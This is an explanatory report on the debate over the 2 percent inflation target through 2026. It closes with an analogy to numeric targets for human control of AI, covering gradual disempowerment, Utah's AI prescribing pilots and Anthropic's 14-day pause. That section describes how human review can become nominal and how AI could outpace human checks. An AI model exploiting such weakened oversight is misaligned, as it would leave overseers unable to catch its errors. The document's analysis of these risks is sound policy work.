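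On 27 August 2020 the committee published a revised statement saying it would seek inflation that "averages 2 percent over time". After a long period below 2 percent, it would probably aim for inflation "moderately above 2 percent for some time". This was a mild form of the make-up strategy. If inflation had averaged 1.5 percent for five years, five years at 2.5 percent would bring the average to 2. People who believed the committee would do this would expect an extra half-point of inflation after a slump, which would lower the real interest rate at the lower bound by half a point. A 4 percent target would lower it by 2 points. The committee did not say over how many years it would calculate the average, so outsiders could not work out how much extra inflation to expect. It also said it would respond when employment fell short of its maximum level, but no longer when employment rose above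 it.

The Fed did not examine the 2 percent target in its review, so the review is not evidence that 2 percent was still the best target. Gourio and colleagues report that policymakers had come to see the 2012 statement as "quasi-constitutional", something to reaffirm each year and seldom change. By 2019 policymakers were willing to change how they responded when inflation missed 2 percent, but not the target itself.

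### The neutral rate in 2025

The case for a higher target weakens if the neutral real rate rises, and by 2025 estimates for the United States had risen somewhat. At the end of 2019 the median Fed policymaker expected the policy rate to settle at 2.5 percent in the long run, which implies a neutral real rate of 0.5 percent after subtracting the 2 percent inflation target. By the end of 2025 the expected long-run policy rate was 3 percent, implying a neutral real rate of 1 percent. In the euro area, European Central Bank staff estimated in early 2025 that the neutral policy rate was 1.75 to 2.25 percent, which implies a neutral real rate close to zero.

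At a neutral rate of 1 percent, a recession that calls for a 5-point cut leaves the Fed 2 points short, compared with 2.5 points in 2019. Andrade and colleagues started from a neutral rate of 2.5 percent and a best target of about 2 percent, and found that the target should rise almost point for point as the neutral rate falls. Extending that relationship further than they did gives a target of about 4 percent for a neutral rate of 0.5 percent, and about 3.5 percent for a neutral rate of 1 percent. Individual policymakers' estimates of the neutral rate at the end of 2025 ran from about 0.6 to 1.9 percent, which would put the best target between about 2.6 and 3.9 percent. *The Optimal Inflation Target and the Natural Rate of Interest*, a summary on the Boston Fed's website, concludes that central banks should reassess the target whenever they reassess the neutral rate. A bank that followed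 this advice closely would change its target every few years, based on an estimate its own officials disagreed about.

The best inflation target also depends on how often interest rates reach zero. The Fed's rate was there from December 2008 to December 2015 and again from March 2020 to March 2022, nine of the sixty-six years from 1960 to 2025, or about 14 percent of the time. Coibion and colleagues found a best inflation rate of 3 percent when they assumed a frequency close to that, and 1.5 percent when they assumed a much lower one. Two episodes are not much to estimate a frequency from, and a pandemic caused the second. But anyone who accepts the Coibion model has less reason to prefer 1.5 percent than in 2011.

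## 2021 to 2026: high inflation and the case against changing the number

American inflation rose above 2 percent in early 2021 and had not returned to 2 percent by the autumn of 2026. Consumer price inflation peaked at 9.1 percent in the United States in the year to June 2022 and at 10.6 percent in the euro area in the year to October 2022. In the 2010s, advocates of a 3 or 4 percent target had to explain how central banks that could not raise inflation to 2 percent would reach a higher target. Once inflation was above 3 percent, they no longer had to explain this and could simply ask why it should fall further.

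### The calls for 3 percent

Olivier Blanchard, whose 2010 paper had used 4 percent as its example, wrote in the Financial Times in November 2022 that he now thought the right target was about 3 percent. He expected an intense debate, once inflation had fallen to that level, about whether lowering it by the last percentage point was worth a further slowdown. *Should the ECB revise its inflation target*, from the French research institute OFCE, made a similar case for the euro area. It argued that moderately higher inflation had not unsettled expectations, so forcing inflation back to 2 percent might not be worth the lost growth and jobs.

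This argument differed from Laurence Ball's. Ball wanted higher inflation because it leaves more room to cut interest rates in a recession, which is true whatever the current inflation rate. The newer argument is about the economic harm of getting inflation back down to 2 percent, so it applies only while inflation is above 2 percent.

That cost was at issue again in late 2026. The PCE price index, the Federal Reserve's target measure, rose by 3.8 percent in the year to October, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). Excluding food and energy, the increase was 3.3 percent. Marketplace's *Rising inflation strengthens case for Fed rate hikes* (2026) described the overall rate as a five-month high. The Fed's policy rate stood at 3.75 to 4 percent, and traders were almost certain the Fed would raise it by a quarter of a point at its meeting of 8 and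 9 December. In August, Fed chairman Kevin Warsh had told the Jackson Hole conference "We have work to do" on inflation, according to ABC News' *Fed's Warsh* (2026).

Bill Ackman, who runs the hedge fund Pershing Square, called the 2 percent goal misguided in a post on X on the evening of Sunday 22 November (MarketWatch, *The U.S. may enter a recession if the Fed raises rates*, 2026). He wrote that "3% inflation is a more realistic ambition in the new world". He argued that when the Fed chose its target, the world did not have today's geopolitical risk, military spending, tariffs, retreat from global trade and huge investment in AI infrastructure and energy. He also said that if the Fed kept raising rates to reach 2 percent, it would cause a recession at home and abroad. Warsh had already rejected a higher target, according to Ehsan's *Bill Ackman Says the Fed Is "About to Make Another Mistake"*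 (2026).

Ackman's reasons fit poorly with the older case for a higher target. An investment boom and heavy military spending increase the demand for borrowed money, which tends to raise the neutral real rate and so weakens Ball's argument. A tariff that goes up once and stays there raises prices once but does not add to inflation every year. A better version of Ackman's argument would use the fact that employers rarely cut pay. If the economy has to move workers and capital toward defence and energy, pay in those industries must rise relative to pay elsewhere, which is easier when average pay is growing faster. This would justify some extra inflation while the shift lasts, but not a permanent target of 3 percent.

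His warning about recession has more support. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that the Fed would have to raise its rate from about 4 percent to 6.75 percent by the end of 2027, or eleven quarter-point increases, to bring consumer price inflation down to 2 percent (Pringle 2026, *Bill Ackman says the U.S. economy could be headed for another recession*). Slok's figure may be somewhat higher than the Fed would need, because consumer price inflation usually runs above the PCE measure that the Fed targets, although the two were nearly equal that autumn. Paul Donovan, an economist at the bank UBS, thought Ackman might be right. He argued that the Fed can't influence oil prices and has little influence over demand from AI, so it could offset them only by pushing the rest of the economy close to recession.

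No forecast that Pringle lists comes near Slok's path. Deutsche Bank expected three rate increases by March 2027, and Goldman Sachs expected two more in 2027 and then cuts by the end of the year. Either these forecasters thought inflation would fall with much less tightening, or they expected the Fed to tolerate inflation above 2 percent for some time.

David Beckworth, an economist who writes the newsletter Macroeconomic Policy Nexus, answered Ackman on 4 December. Beckworth (2026) argued in *Time to Give Up on the 2% Inflation Target?* that a move to 3 percent would ruin the Fed's credibility, that the fight against inflation was going better than it looked, and that the public would punish the change. He also gave a motive for raising the target that Ackman had left out, which is that inflation is one way to finance the large deficits the American government faces over the next decade.

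### "Why not 4 or 5?"

Beckworth asks why anyone would take a 3 percent target seriously if the Fed had dropped its 2 percent target when it became inconvenient, and why the Fed would not then settle for 4 or 5. Outsiders cannot see how committed a central bank is, so they have to judge it by what it does. They could not tell a bank with excellent reasons for preferring 3 percent from one that gives up whenever disinflation hurts, because both would announce a 3 percent target while missing the 2 percent one.

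Suppose firms and unions hear such an announcement and think there is a one-in-four chance that the bank will end up at 5 percent. On average they expect inflation of 3.5 percent (three-quarters of 3 plus one-quarter of 5) and set wages and prices accordingly. To hold inflation at 3 percent, the bank then has to keep interest rates high enough to bring inflation below what they expected. Those rates eliminate some of the jobs the bank hoped to save by raising its target from 2 percent.

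Events in 2026 gave this some support. Pringle reports that when investors perceived weakness in the Fed's commitment to 2 percent that summer, they raised their longer-term inflation expectations, and borrowing in the bond market became more expensive. This happened even though the Fed had not proposed changing the target.

Many countries have nevertheless changed their targets and kept control of inflation. *Raising the inflation target*, published by the Brussels research institute Bruegel, points to Poland, Chile, Israel and Mexico, which started with high inflation and lowered their targets in small steps. Each time inflation fell, the central bank lowered the target again, which showed that it was in control. A central bank can't show this by raising its target, since any bank can let inflation rise. These cases therefore show that people can cope with a changing target, but they provide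 little evidence about raising one.

Beckworth argues that the Fed still has credibility, based on forecasts of average inflation over the five years that begin five years from now. Temporary shocks should have faded by then, so the forecasts show what inflation rate people think the Fed will accept. The forecasts from bond prices and from surveys of professional forecasters are both close to the target, after nearly six years of inflation above it. He concludes that bringing inflation down should reduce output relatively little, and that a few rate increases ought to be enough.

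The same evidence strengthens the case against changing the target. New Zealand's forecasters already expected about 2 percent when the midpoint rose to 2 in 2002, but American forecasters in 2026 still expected 2 percent, and a move to 3 would prove them wrong. But the forecasts also show that missing a target for years does less damage than central bankers tend to fear if the bank keeps promising to return to it, though nobody knows how long this can continue.

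How much credibility a central bank loses by changing its target also depends on its reason for the change. A bank that published its estimate of the neutral real rate, and explained how the target followed from it, could point to that estimate when asked "why not 4?" A bank that relied on Ackman's reasons for 3 percent would have no answer, because another round of tariffs or a larger military budget would justify 4 percent equally well.

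### Payments fixed in dollars

Unexpected inflation hurts anyone who is owed a fixed sum, such as a payment of $1,000 due in ten years. With inflation of 2 percent it will buy what $820 buys today, and with 3 percent it will buy what $744 buys:

1 − (1.02 ÷ 1.03)¹⁰ ≈ 0.093

An unexpected move from 2 to 3 percent therefore cuts the real value of the payment by about 9 percent. The loss grows with the time left to run and shrinks if the change takes effect later:

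| Payment due in | Loss if the target changes now (percent) | Loss if it changes in five years (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 years | 4.8 | 0 |
| 10 years | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| 30 years | 25.4 | 21.6 |

A retired worker with a fixed pension of $10,000 a year for twenty years would lose about 9 percent of the pension's total purchasing power. Holders of ordinary government bonds would also lose, but holders of bonds linked to the price index would not.

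Borrowers would gain every dollar that lenders lost, however, so the country as a whole would be poorer only to the extent that the lenders were foreign. Homeowners with fixed-rate mortgages, for example, would gain. The objection is that these losses are unfair, and that lenders who have been caught once may charge for the risk afterwards. Inflation of 9.1 percent instead of 2 already cut the value of every fixed payment by about 6.5 percent in the year to June 2022. Ten years at 3 percent instead of 2 would cut it by about one and a half times as much.

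People who sign contracts after the announcement don't suffer this loss, because they can allow for 3 percent inflation from the start. The change causes the loss only once, so it isn't an argument against 3 percent as a long-term rate.

### Interest on the public debt

Beckworth argues that a government hoping to ease its deficits with higher inflation would be disappointed. Lenders who expect an extra point of inflation demand an extra point of interest, and may add a premium if they trust the central bank less. The point about extra interest is correct but incomplete, because higher inflation also reduces the real value of the debt faster.

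Suppose that public debt equals one year of national income and that the real interest rate is 1 percent. Once the government has refinanced all its old bonds, its yearly costs as a percentage of national income are:

| | Target of 2 percent | Target of 3 percent, fully trusted | Target of 3 percent, with a premium of 0.25 points for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest paid | 3 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Fall in the debt's real value through inflation | 2 | 3 | 3 |
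| Real cost | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

If lenders fully trust the target, the government pays more interest each year but is no worse off. Its published deficit looks larger, which can cause political trouble because budget rules and newspaper headlines usually count interest as it is paid. The real cost comes from the premium lenders charge for as long as they remain doubtful. That premium is another consequence of lost credibility, so it should not be counted twice.

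In the meantime the government gains on the bonds it has already sold, though not on future borrowing. If the average payment on those bonds is due in six years, a surprise move to 3 percent reduces their real value by nearly 6 percent. Investors know this, so they have good reason to be suspicious when a heavily indebted government argues for higher inflation.

### Being out of step with other countries

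If the Fed aimed for 3 percent inflation while the European Central Bank stayed at 2, American prices would rise about 1 percentage point a year faster than prices in the euro area. The dollar would tend to lose about 1 percent a year against the euro, which would roughly cancel the difference for exporters and importers. Firms that trade across the Atlantic would have to allow for this in long contracts, but exchange rates often move by more than 1 percent in a week.

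Australia's experience suggests that having a higher target than other countries does little harm. The midpoint of its target is half a point above that of most other rich countries, and few people blame its economic problems on the gap. Chile and Mexico aim for 3 percent. A higher US target would matter more to countries that fix their currencies to the dollar, because they would import the extra inflation without having a say in the decision.

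Foreign targets have more influence as a standard of respectability, as they did for New Zealand's Treasury in 2002. Norway lowered its target from 2.5 to 2 percent in 2018, in line with most of its trading partners. The first government to abandon 2 percent could not justify its new target by pointing to other countries. Most of this disadvantage would disappear if several large central banks changed their targets together, but each would have to wait for the others.

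### Inflation that people notice

Beckworth considers the public's dislike of inflation the most important and least appreciated political objection to raising the target. He cites studies of the 2024 election that found larger swings toward Donald Trump in counties where prices had outpaced earnings, and a Gallup poll from November 2026 in which inflation ranked second among the country's problems, behind government leadership. He thinks raising the target would add to public anger at the Fed and probably bring a rebuke from Congress.

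These polls measured reactions to inflation that arrived suddenly and outpaced pay, so they do not show how people would feel about a steady 3 percent with pay also rising a point faster. Ball is optimistic. Lahart (2024), in *Some economists think 4% would give the Fed more room*, quotes him as saying that people who were used to 4 percent inflation "would not be especially unhappy about it".

Research on attention is more useful here because it concerns the rate at which inflation becomes a nuisance. Beckworth cites two 2026 papers, one by Oleg Korenok, David Munro and Jiayi Chen and the other by Olivier Pfäuti, which put the threshold for paying attention to inflation at roughly 3 to 4 percent. Below that, most people ignore inflation, which is how Alan Greenspan defined price stability. Above it, they follow prices closely and build them into wage demands, so a temporary shock is more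 likely to become lasting inflation.

A target of 3 percent would not reliably pass this test, because no central bank hits its target exactly. Suppose inflation is normally distributed around the target with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and people begin to notice it at 3.5 percent. Inflation would then be above that threshold about 7 percent of the time with a 2 percent target, about 31 percent of the time with a 3 percent target, and most of the time with a 4 percent target.

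This is the best argument for staying at 2 percent because it identifies a harm that would continue long after the change. Its weakness is that the threshold may depend on what people are used to. Nearly all the evidence from recent decades comes from countries where about 2 percent was normal, and a person who had lived with 3 percent for twenty years might not notice inflation until it reached 4.5. The choice between Ball's position and Beckworth's depends on whether thresholds adapt fully, which would favor Ball, or are fixed, which would favor Beckworth. The studies do not settle this because no rich country has recently spent twenty years at a steady 3 or 4 percent.

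### Weighing one-off costs against lasting ones

Coibion and colleagues found in the main version of their model that eliminating the problems caused by the lower bound on interest rates was worth at most 0.08 percent of consumption a year. If each year counts 3 percent less than the one before, these gains are worth about 2.7 percent of one year's consumption in total (0.08 divided by 0.03). A change of target that eliminated the problems would justify a one-off cost up to that size, but only if living with higher inflation did no harm.

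Ackman's proposal has the opposite structure, because its main benefit, avoiding the pain of further disinflation, comes only once. With a sacrifice ratio of 1.5, lowering inflation from 3 percent to 2 reduces output by 1.5 percent of one year's total. Avoiding that loss is worth about 0.045 percent of output a year when spread over all future years at the same 3 percent discount rate. If 3 percent inflation did more lasting damage than that, through taxes on savers, distorted prices or a public that notices inflation more often, accepting it would leave the country worse off. The country might still gain if the extra room to cut interest rates was worth more than the damage, but that is Ball's argument and doesn't depend on where inflation is now.

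These figures are only illustrations, and a much higher sacrifice ratio would strengthen Ackman's case. But they show why the lasting costs deserve more attention than bondholders' losses, which are larger and easier to calculate but happen only once and are mostly matched by other people's gains.

### No good moment

Even a government that was sure it wanted a 3 percent target would have trouble choosing when to announce it. When inflation is below target, a higher target looks unreachable, as Japan's target did for years after 2013. A central bank that announces a 3 percent target while inflation is stuck at 1 percent mainly draws attention to its failure. When inflation is above target, raising the target looks like surrender, as Beckworth's title and subtitle suggest. When inflation is on target, the policy appears to be working, so nobody sees a need to change it.

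Canada was an example of the last case in February 2025. Inflation had returned to 2 percent when the Bank of Canada's governor, Tiff Macklem, opened a review of its policy. "Now is not the time to question the anchor," he said, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Macklem says not the time to rethink 2% inflation target* (2025). He had good reason to be cautious, because the United States was threatening tariffs that could cut Canadian output by nearly 3 percent over two years. Yet a central bank is unlikely to get a much better time to consider the question than when inflation is at the target and expectations are steady.

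One of several solutions economists have proposed is to get inflation down to 2 percent first and raise the target afterwards. Lahart reports one economist's view that the Fed needs to do this to protect its credibility. This approach would answer the charge of surrender, but the country would have to endure the full disinflation and then push inflation up again. Employers and workers who had just been persuaded to expect 2 percent might well feel misled. Once inflation was at 2 percent, the government would also be back in Macklem's position.

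Lahart also describes how policymakers could raise the target quietly. They could keep 2 percent on paper, accept inflation staying slightly above it, and adopt a higher target some years later, when people had grown used to the higher rate. Blanchard thought in 2022 that central banks might do something like this. Something similar happened in New Zealand before 2002, when inflation averaged about 2 percent under a target with a lower midpoint, though the Reserve Bank had not planned it. Doing this deliberately would require officials to mislead the public about their aim, and a published target is valuable because people can plan around it. Bond investors' reaction in the summer of 2026 suggests that they would notice the change before officials were ready to admit it.

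Announcing the change years in advance would be more honest. The government might announce in 2027 that the target would rise to 3 percent in 2032. Five years' notice would remove the loss on payments due within that time and halve it on a payment due in ten years, though a thirty-year bond would still lose more than a fifth of its real value. Bond prices would fall on the day of the announcement because investors would immediately account for the higher future inflation. A later government could also cancel the change or bring it forward, so nobody could be certain until 2032 which target would apply. In most countries the plan would have to survive at least one election, and the new target would have no track record.

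Another suggestion is to replace the single figure with a band, such as 2 to 3 percent. The band would still include the old number, so the central bank could say it had not abandoned 2 percent. But people may take the top of the band for the real target, as New Zealanders' inflation expectations often suggested they did in the 1990s and 2000s, or conclude that the bank does not care where in the band inflation is. Inflation in the United States would also have been above this band in October 2026, at 3.8 percent overall and 3.3 percent without food and energy, so the Fed would still have missed its target.

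Changing the target in small steps of a quarter or half a percentage point would reduce the losses from each change, but it would raise Beckworth's question, since people would expect another step after each one. All these schemes work better when the central bank has set a date years in advance for reconsidering the target, as several central banks have.

### The 2025 reviews in Washington and Frankfurt

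The Federal Reserve began its second public review of monetary policy in late 2024 and announced beforehand that it would keep the 2 percent goal and not make it a focus of the review. Jerome Powell, then the chairman, presented the result in August 2025. The Fed dropped its 2020 promise to let inflation run above 2 percent after a long period below it. Within a year of that promise, inflation had risen far above 2 percent for other reasons, so no deliberate overshoot had been needed. The revised statement also put less emphasis on the lower bound on interest rates.

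The Fed changed its strategy in 2020 and again in 2025 without reconsidering its 2 percent target. In 2020 it kept the target because inflation had been too low and it looked for other ways to raise inflation. By 2025 inflation had been too high, and the Fed wanted to show that it was serious about getting back to 2 percent.

The European Central Bank finished its own exercise in June 2025, when euro area inflation was about 2 percent. It called this an assessment of its 2021 strategy, which was more modest than a full review. The bank confirmed its symmetric 2 percent target and said it would respond forcefully or persistently to large, lasting deviations in either direction. Its 2021 statement had linked such a response mainly to interest rates near the lower bound, so the surge in inflation changed how the bank described its reaction but not its target. The next assessment is due in 2030.

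### Canada's five-yearly renewals

Canada has the most regular procedure for reviewing its target. The government and the Bank of Canada renew their agreement every five years. In a February 2025 speech published by the BIS, Macklem called this "a strength of our system" because it lets them ask whether the framework is still the best one for the future. The Bank studied a target below 2 percent before the 2011 renewal and one above 2 percent before the 2016 renewal. It has also considered targets for the price level and for total national spending. Each time it kept 2 percent and made minor adjustments.

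The 2026 review was narrower. BNN Bloomberg's report of the February speech described it as the first time since 1995 that the Bank had ruled out reconsidering the number. In August, Macklem confirmed that the Bank would not do so, saying that the target had helped to anchor expectations (BNN Bloomberg, *Bank of Canada Governor will not review 2% inflation target next year*, 2025). He added that day that the inflation of 2022 had been a painful reminder of how much Canadians disliked it, and that their familiarity with 2 percent had steadied expectations "through thick and thin" (quoted in Dubey, *Bank of Canada aims for flexibility in rate-setting framework review, says Macklem*, 2025). The speech, published by the Bank of Canada (2025), was mostly about how the Bank could adapt to more frequent supply disruptions.

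The Bank of Canada took the 2 percent target as settled and used its review to study how to reach it. *Renewing Canada's monetary policy framework* lists the review's three research topics: how to respond to supply shocks, how to measure underlying inflation, and how housing costs and monetary policy affect each other. The answer to the first could still affect which target is best, since a central bank that faces more supply shocks will miss any target more often.

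The Bank of Canada also consulted ordinary Canadians, private-sector economists, think tanks and consumer advocates. BNN Bloomberg's *Public support is strong for 2% inflation target, Bank of Canada says* (2026) summarizes the results, which came out in June 2026. The Bank found strong support for 2 percent. But participants in community meetings did not want prices to rise further, which taken literally means zero inflation. They saw higher interest rates as adding to their cost of living, although the Bank raises rates to bring inflation down. Many felt that the consumer price index did not match what they paid in shops, which reduced their trust in the index and in the Bank.

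These answers support low and predictable inflation much more clearly than they support any particular target. They also weaken the claim that the public would accept 3 percent without complaint. But the Bank had ruled out other numbers more than a year before it published the results, so the consultation could not have led to a different target.

On 5 November 2026 the Bank of Canada and the government renewed the 2 percent target, the midpoint of a 1 to 3 percent range, for January 2027 to December 2031. They published the decision minutes after the federal budget and a week after the Bank had raised its interest rate for the first time in three years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal* (2026). In their joint statement (Bank of Canada, 2026), they agreed that monetary policy helps Canadians most by keeping inflation "low, stable and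 predictable", which a steady 1.5 or 2.5 percent would also be. Macklem's speech defending the decision later that month was titled *A trusted anchor in uncertain waters*, and by then 2 percent was being kept largely because people trusted it.

### Right or entrenched?

Canada has confirmed its 2 percent target at six renewals since 2001. How strongly this supports the number depends on how likely a review would be to keep a badly chosen one. Suppose a review keeps a well-chosen number 95 times in 100. If it would also keep a badly chosen number 90 times in 100, because the alternatives get no hearing or a change looks too risky, six confirmations multiply the odds that the number is well chosen by only about 1.4. If it would keep a badly chosen number only 50 times in 100, they multiply those odds by about 47.

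Some of the Canadian reviews examined targets above and below 2 percent and could in principle have led to either, so their results provide some evidence about the best number. Canada's 2026 renewal and the Fed's 2025 review provide almost none, because both institutions had decided to keep 2 percent before they started. They may have been right to decide in advance. Openly debating a higher target while inflation is rising can itself unsettle expectations, and a central bank's researchers have limited time.

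A target can also be worth keeping even if nobody would choose it today. If 2.5 percent were slightly better than 2 in the long run, but the gain was smaller than the cost of moving, careful reviewers would confirm 2 percent every time. They would be right to keep it, but their decisions would not show that it was the best target. To show whether 2 percent is the best target or just too costly to change, a review would have to publish both the target it would choose if it were starting afresh and the cost of moving there. Canada's renewals have sometimes come close to this. The most recent one, in November 2026, did not attempt it and kept the target for another five years, during which Canadians will sign more mortgages, leases and wage agreements that assume 2 percent inflation.

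## What the inflation target implies for early targets for human control of AI

Canada's 2 percent inflation target began as a step toward a lower one and will now last until at least 2031. Regulators and companies have begun to publish numbers for human control of artificial intelligence (AI), most of them about a year old or younger. If an early number can last for decades regardless of why it was chosen, it matters how people choose these numbers.

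A human-control target is a stated level of human decision, review or veto that people intend to keep in an activity AI systems perform. For example, a rule might require a physician to check one in ten of the prescriptions an AI system issues.

### Losing influence by small steps

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower route to catastrophe than the sudden seizure of power in many stories about AI, one that needs neither a hostile system nor a single great advance. Firms, governments and audiences turn over more and more tasks to AI because it does them better or more cheaply. As the economy, culture and the state come to need people less, people lose influence over them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) stresses that the individual decisions to delegate are often rational, so this may happen without anyone making an obvious mistake.

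Governments depend on their citizens' work and the taxes it yields, which gives them a reason to listen to their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, compares a future without that dependence to rentier states, which live mainly on oil revenue and can afford to neglect their people. The comparison shows that such neglect is possible but not that it is inevitable, since Norway has large oil revenues and a responsive government.

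People usually know when they lose their jobs or political rights, but losing influence over culture may be harder to notice. Culture shapes what people want, as *Memetic Capture* (2026) points out, so someone whose values have shifted under the influence of AI may think they have simply changed their mind. Elections and consumer boycotts offer little protection if people don't notice the loss.

These are arguments about what could happen, and they have critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such scenarios all assume AI will keep improving without interruption. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in how people already use AI, but treats the process Kulveit and colleagues describe as more permanent and structural. So evidence that some users rely too heavily on a chatbot does not show that societies are losing control of their institutions.

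Still, a stated level of human control is attractive because people's sense of what is normal may shift as control changes, and they would then need a record from before the change began. Roger Douglas had a similar reason for naming a number in 1988, when New Zealanders were getting used to inflation of 5 to 7 percent. A descriptive baseline, such as the share of prescriptions physicians decided in 2026, would differ from a normative target, which would state the share they ought to decide.

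The comparison with inflation targets is this report's own and does not come from this literature. It is an argument by analogy, so its strength depends on how similar the two cases are.

### The numbers already in use

Utah has some of the most specific numbers. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the field agrees. Under the office's first agreement on prescriptions, Doctronic uses AI to renew medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) incorporates the company's proposal, which has three stages. A physician checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every decision afterwards. From then on, they review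 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. That part of the proposal lists what the physicians will look at, such as drug interactions and medical history, but doesn't explain why 250 patients are enough.

The same figures of 250 and 1,000 are used in an agreement with a second company, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, but they refer to requests instead of patients. Legion also has to reach a pass mark, according to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98 percent of the first 250 cases and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000.

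Applicants may propose benchmarks, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the regulating agency must approve them with advice from outside clinicians, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office has also changed Doctronic's first threshold. The company used to become eligible for the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines has to reach 250 separately. If there were eight groups, physicians would have to check 2,000 prescriptions in advance instead of 250. The office changed what the threshold measures without changing the number, much as the Federal Reserve's 2 percent goal became looser when the Fed moved to another price index.

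A third company, Nolla Health, started a pilot in the autumn of 2026 in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription in the first stage, which covers 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week. Everyone quoted New Zealand's simple band of 0 to 2 percent the same way, but accounts of the pilot's rules differ. The state's own description is stricter about the first stage, requiring approval from two independent physicians, and it sets the later sampling at 10 percent or more of cases a month.

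Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, has chosen a period of time instead of a share of decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable. He called this an experiment. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check them. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued that progress should be slow enough for risk prevention to keep up. That is a reason to wait, but justifying 14 days in particular would require knowing how long the necessary checks take.

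Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters, as cited in Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). He said the company's own figure could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Critics think 14 days is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous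 model during each wait.

The best-known numbers in AI law count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, not the degree of human control over it. Developers whose models exceed these thresholds have extra duties, such as reporting to the government or assessing risks. An American executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, a tenth as many. Both figures were close to the amount used to train the largest models of 2023. By outside estimates, GPT-4, the leading model of that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American one.

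President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but legislators had already put its number in their drafts. California and New York both used 10²⁶ in the frontier AI laws they passed later that year.

| Number | Who chose it | Why have a number | End date or way to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic: 250 patients checked in advance, 1,000 afterwards | The company proposed it and the state approved it | Patient safety | 12 months, with at most two extensions of 12 months |
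| Nolla: 100 patients checked in advance, then 500 afterwards | The same procedure | Patient safety | Ends on 5 October 2027 |
| Anthropic: 14 days | The company | Time for safety work to keep up | An experiment; the wait could grow |
| 10²⁵ operations | EU legislators | To single out the most capable models | The European Commission can amend it |
| 10²⁶ operations | The White House, then California and New York | The same | California officials must advise each year, from 2027, on whether to update it |

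Utah's large, round numbers are stages on the way to less control, as Canada's first inflation targets were stages on the way to less inflation. The figure most like a lasting target is the sampling rate at the end, which is 5 to 10 percent for Doctronic and at least 10 percent in the state's account of Nolla's pilot. It has attracted less attention than the 100 and the 250, but companies will work under it for longest if the pilots succeed.

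### The missing price index

New Zealand's officials had to choose an inflation target, but they did not have to invent a way to measure inflation, because the consumer price index already existed.

There is nothing like this for human control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale for a society's effective human agency that runs from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). The paper presents the scale as conceptual shorthand and acknowledges that any value depends on judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Two careful people could disagree about whether a country's value had risen or fallen over ten years.

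Even in one narrow task, the level of human control depends on what one counts. Utah requires every prescription to carry the name of a licensed physician, who may approve it directly or through a protocol written for the AI. In Doctronic's last stage, human control of routine renewals is 100 percent if one counts those that carry a physician's name, 5 to 10 percent if one counts those a physician later reviews, and zero if one counts those a physician sees before they reach the pharmacy.

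A review rate also says nothing about the quality of the review. What matters to patients is closer to this:

share of errors found = share of decisions reviewed × share of errors that reviewers notice

| Decisions reviewed (percent) | Errors that reviewers notice (percent) | Errors found (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 90 | 9 |

A physician who approves every AI decision with barely a glance satisfies a rule requiring 100 percent review, but finds fewer errors than a colleague who studies one case in ten. If a clinic's reviewer has 2,000 decisions to approve in an eight-hour day, each one gets about 14 seconds. The review rate then overstates how much scrutiny the decisions get. This resembles the measurement bias in a price index, except that nobody has a good estimate of its size. The bias probably grows over time, because a reviewer who has seen the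 AI get a thousand cases right has less reason to look hard at the next one.

Rates of agreement have a related problem. When a physician agrees with the AI 98 percent of the time, either the AI is nearly always right or the physician has stopped questioning it, and the higher the rate, the harder it is to tell which. A company can also cut its review costs once agreement is high enough, which gives it a reason to prefer agreeable reviewers. Utah has some protection against this, since the office verifies key figures and says that outside auditors examine the decision logs.

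The pass mark can also be too easy. For pilots like Nolla's, Utah requires at least 95 percent agreement before the company can leave the first stage. Nolla reported at the launch that clinicians already agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations. John Crow's joke about inflation targets that merely match the current rate would apply here too. But Utah also has a stricter condition, that the system must not miss a single "hard stop", a situation such as pregnancy in which it has to hand the case to a person.

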